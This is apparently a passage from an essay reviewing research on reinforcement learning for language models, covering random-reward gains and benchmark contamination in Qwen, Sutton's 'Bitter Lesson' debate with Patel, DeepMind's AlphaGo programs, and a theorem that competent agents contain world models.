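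Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something the model already had. Researchers disagree about what that was. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to a safeguard in the RL algorithm, which limits how much one update can raise the probability of a token:

π_new ≤ (1 + ε) π_old

With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 50 per cent can gain 10 points, while one at 1 per cent can gain only 0.2 points. Training can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do, whatever the reward. For Qwen, that included writing code to work through problems.

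Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's pre-training data had included the test. They gave Qwen the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1, a model of similar size, did so 3.8 per cent of the time. Qwen also answered 53.6 per cent of the problems correctly from the partial text. It completed none of the problems published after its release. Part of the apparent gain from RL also came from the prompt format, which had lowered Qwen's score before RL.

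The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the corpus. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these, and the model trained with them did better than it had in 16 attempts before training. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's arithmetic. The model therefore did learn from ground truth on problems it had not memorised.

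Contamination may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found similar gains in Llama and QwQ models, and calculated that the safeguard's effect is too small to teach a model anything by itself. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of task. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), correct, incorrect and random rewards all improved Qwen's answers to the same questions on a newer benchmark, perhaps because the model had learned the expected answer format.

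*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open because the experiments used different prompts, settings and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes that random rewards can make a behaviour more usable if the model can already produce it in response to the prompt. On any of these accounts, an improvement after RL is evidence of correction only if random rewards don't also produce it. Improvements on Wu and colleagues' new arithmetic problems meet this condition, but improvements on MATH-500 don't.

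### Sutton's claim about human knowledge

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that AI methods built on human knowledge give quick results but lose in the long run to general methods that can use more computation. When Patel asked why learning from experience could not start with a language model, Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge did not have to be bad, but in practice always had been. He speculated that researchers become psychologically locked into the approach. Later in the interview, he called the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that might not hold for the next 70.

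His claim is therefore about researchers, so experiments on networks cannot directly confirm or refute it. The history is also less uniform than "always" implies. Sutton described Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon as a precursor of AlphaGo. TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself, but it became stronger when Tesauro also gave it board features that human experts had designed.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes something close to the lock-in that worries Sutton. AI developers buy RL environments that teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel quotes Beren Millidge, who compares this to the era of expert systems, when programmers wrote down specialists' rules by hand. Millidge thinks the need for so many expert examples suggests that the models lack the core ability to learn. But a model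 in such an environment does learn from the results of its own actions, which an expert system could not do. People still decide what it practises, so it is unlikely to discover mistakes outside those skills.

### AlphaGo and its successors

Sutton and Patel both use Google DeepMind's Go programs as an example. To build AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, David Silver and colleagues first trained a network to predict strong human players' moves in about 30 million positions. They then improved a copy with RL by having it play earlier versions of itself. The improved copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original.

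AlphaGo also searched ahead, using a network to suggest which moves to consider. The original network did this better than the improved copy, although it was the weaker player. The researchers suggested that this was because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while RL had concentrated on the single best one. Yue and colleagues found a similar narrowing in language models. A policy that copies many people can be a mediocre player and still be a good starting point for exploration, because it gives more of the alternatives a reasonable probability.

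AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, started from random play and used no human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network was playing better within 24 hours. As Sutton says, predicting what an expert would do and choosing a good move were different skills.

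The comparison does not settle his argument with Patel, because the network trained on human games received no RL afterwards. AlphaGo Master comes closer to the case they disagree about. It used much the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used some features designed by people. It beat leading professionals 60 games to none, then lost to a larger AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Because the two programs also differed in size and features, the score does not show whether starting from human games weakened Master, or by how much.

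AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi in 2018. Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero was an improvement because it used experience instead of human knowledge. Patel replied that AlphaGo had also been superhuman, and that human data isn't necessarily harmful but stops helping much once there is enough experience. The results fit both views, since human games were unnecessary in Go but starting from them did not prevent superhuman play.

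Go is unusually easy for a program to learn without human knowledge. A beginner that plays against itself doesn't have to wait long for its first win, and a program that has the exact rules can easily play millions of games. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million.

A robot in a kitchen has none of these advantages. It has to discover what its actions do, it may break things in the process, and random movements will almost never cook a meal. Exploration that is quick and safe in Go can be too slow or dangerous in a kitchen, so an imperfect starting point from text is more useful there. The difficulty of exploring also makes the mistakes in that starting point harder to correct.

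### What a competent agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves that an agent which can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a transition model, however it was trained. An agent with a wrong transition model would therefore fail at some goal.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can fully observe it. The transition probabilities must be fixed, and the agent must be able to reach any state from any other. The agent accepts goals made up of ordered steps, such as fetching the key and then opening the door. For every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is between 0 and 1.

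Suppose a stiff door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and an experimenter wants to recover this probability from the agent's behaviour. She lets the agent commit with its first move to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most r times in 100 pushes or that it opens more than r times. A competent agent chooses the second goal when r is small and the first when r is large. It switches when r is near 70, so she can infer the probability from the switching point.

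If P is the true probability and N the number of pushes, the estimate is wrong by at most about

√( P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)) )

With δ at 0.1, this is about 0.05 for 100 pushes and 0.005 for 10,000. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. By repeating the procedure for every state and action, the experimenter can recover the whole transition model without looking inside the network.

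The guarantee does not hold for agents that pursue only one-step goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to open the door, but not how likely that is. The theorem also does not show that the network stores its model in a form that a probe could read, or that it uses the model to plan.

The theorem applies to agents that can already reach a wide range of goals in an environment. A base model has not been shown to do this, however well it predicts text, so the theorem leaves open whether it has a transition model. If RL turns the base model into an agent that meets the theorem's conditions, that agent has a transition model, but the theorem doesn't determine how much of it came from text and how much from experience.

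These conditions are hard to meet. Many real actions can't be undone, such as buying the wrong product or breaking a plate, and no agent sees the full state of the world. RL on a single task also doesn't make an agent general. An agent that only has to reach the exit can avoid harmless green blocks forever at no loss if another route is equally short. If it also had to cross a room full of them, it could succeed only by correcting its belief that they are harmful.
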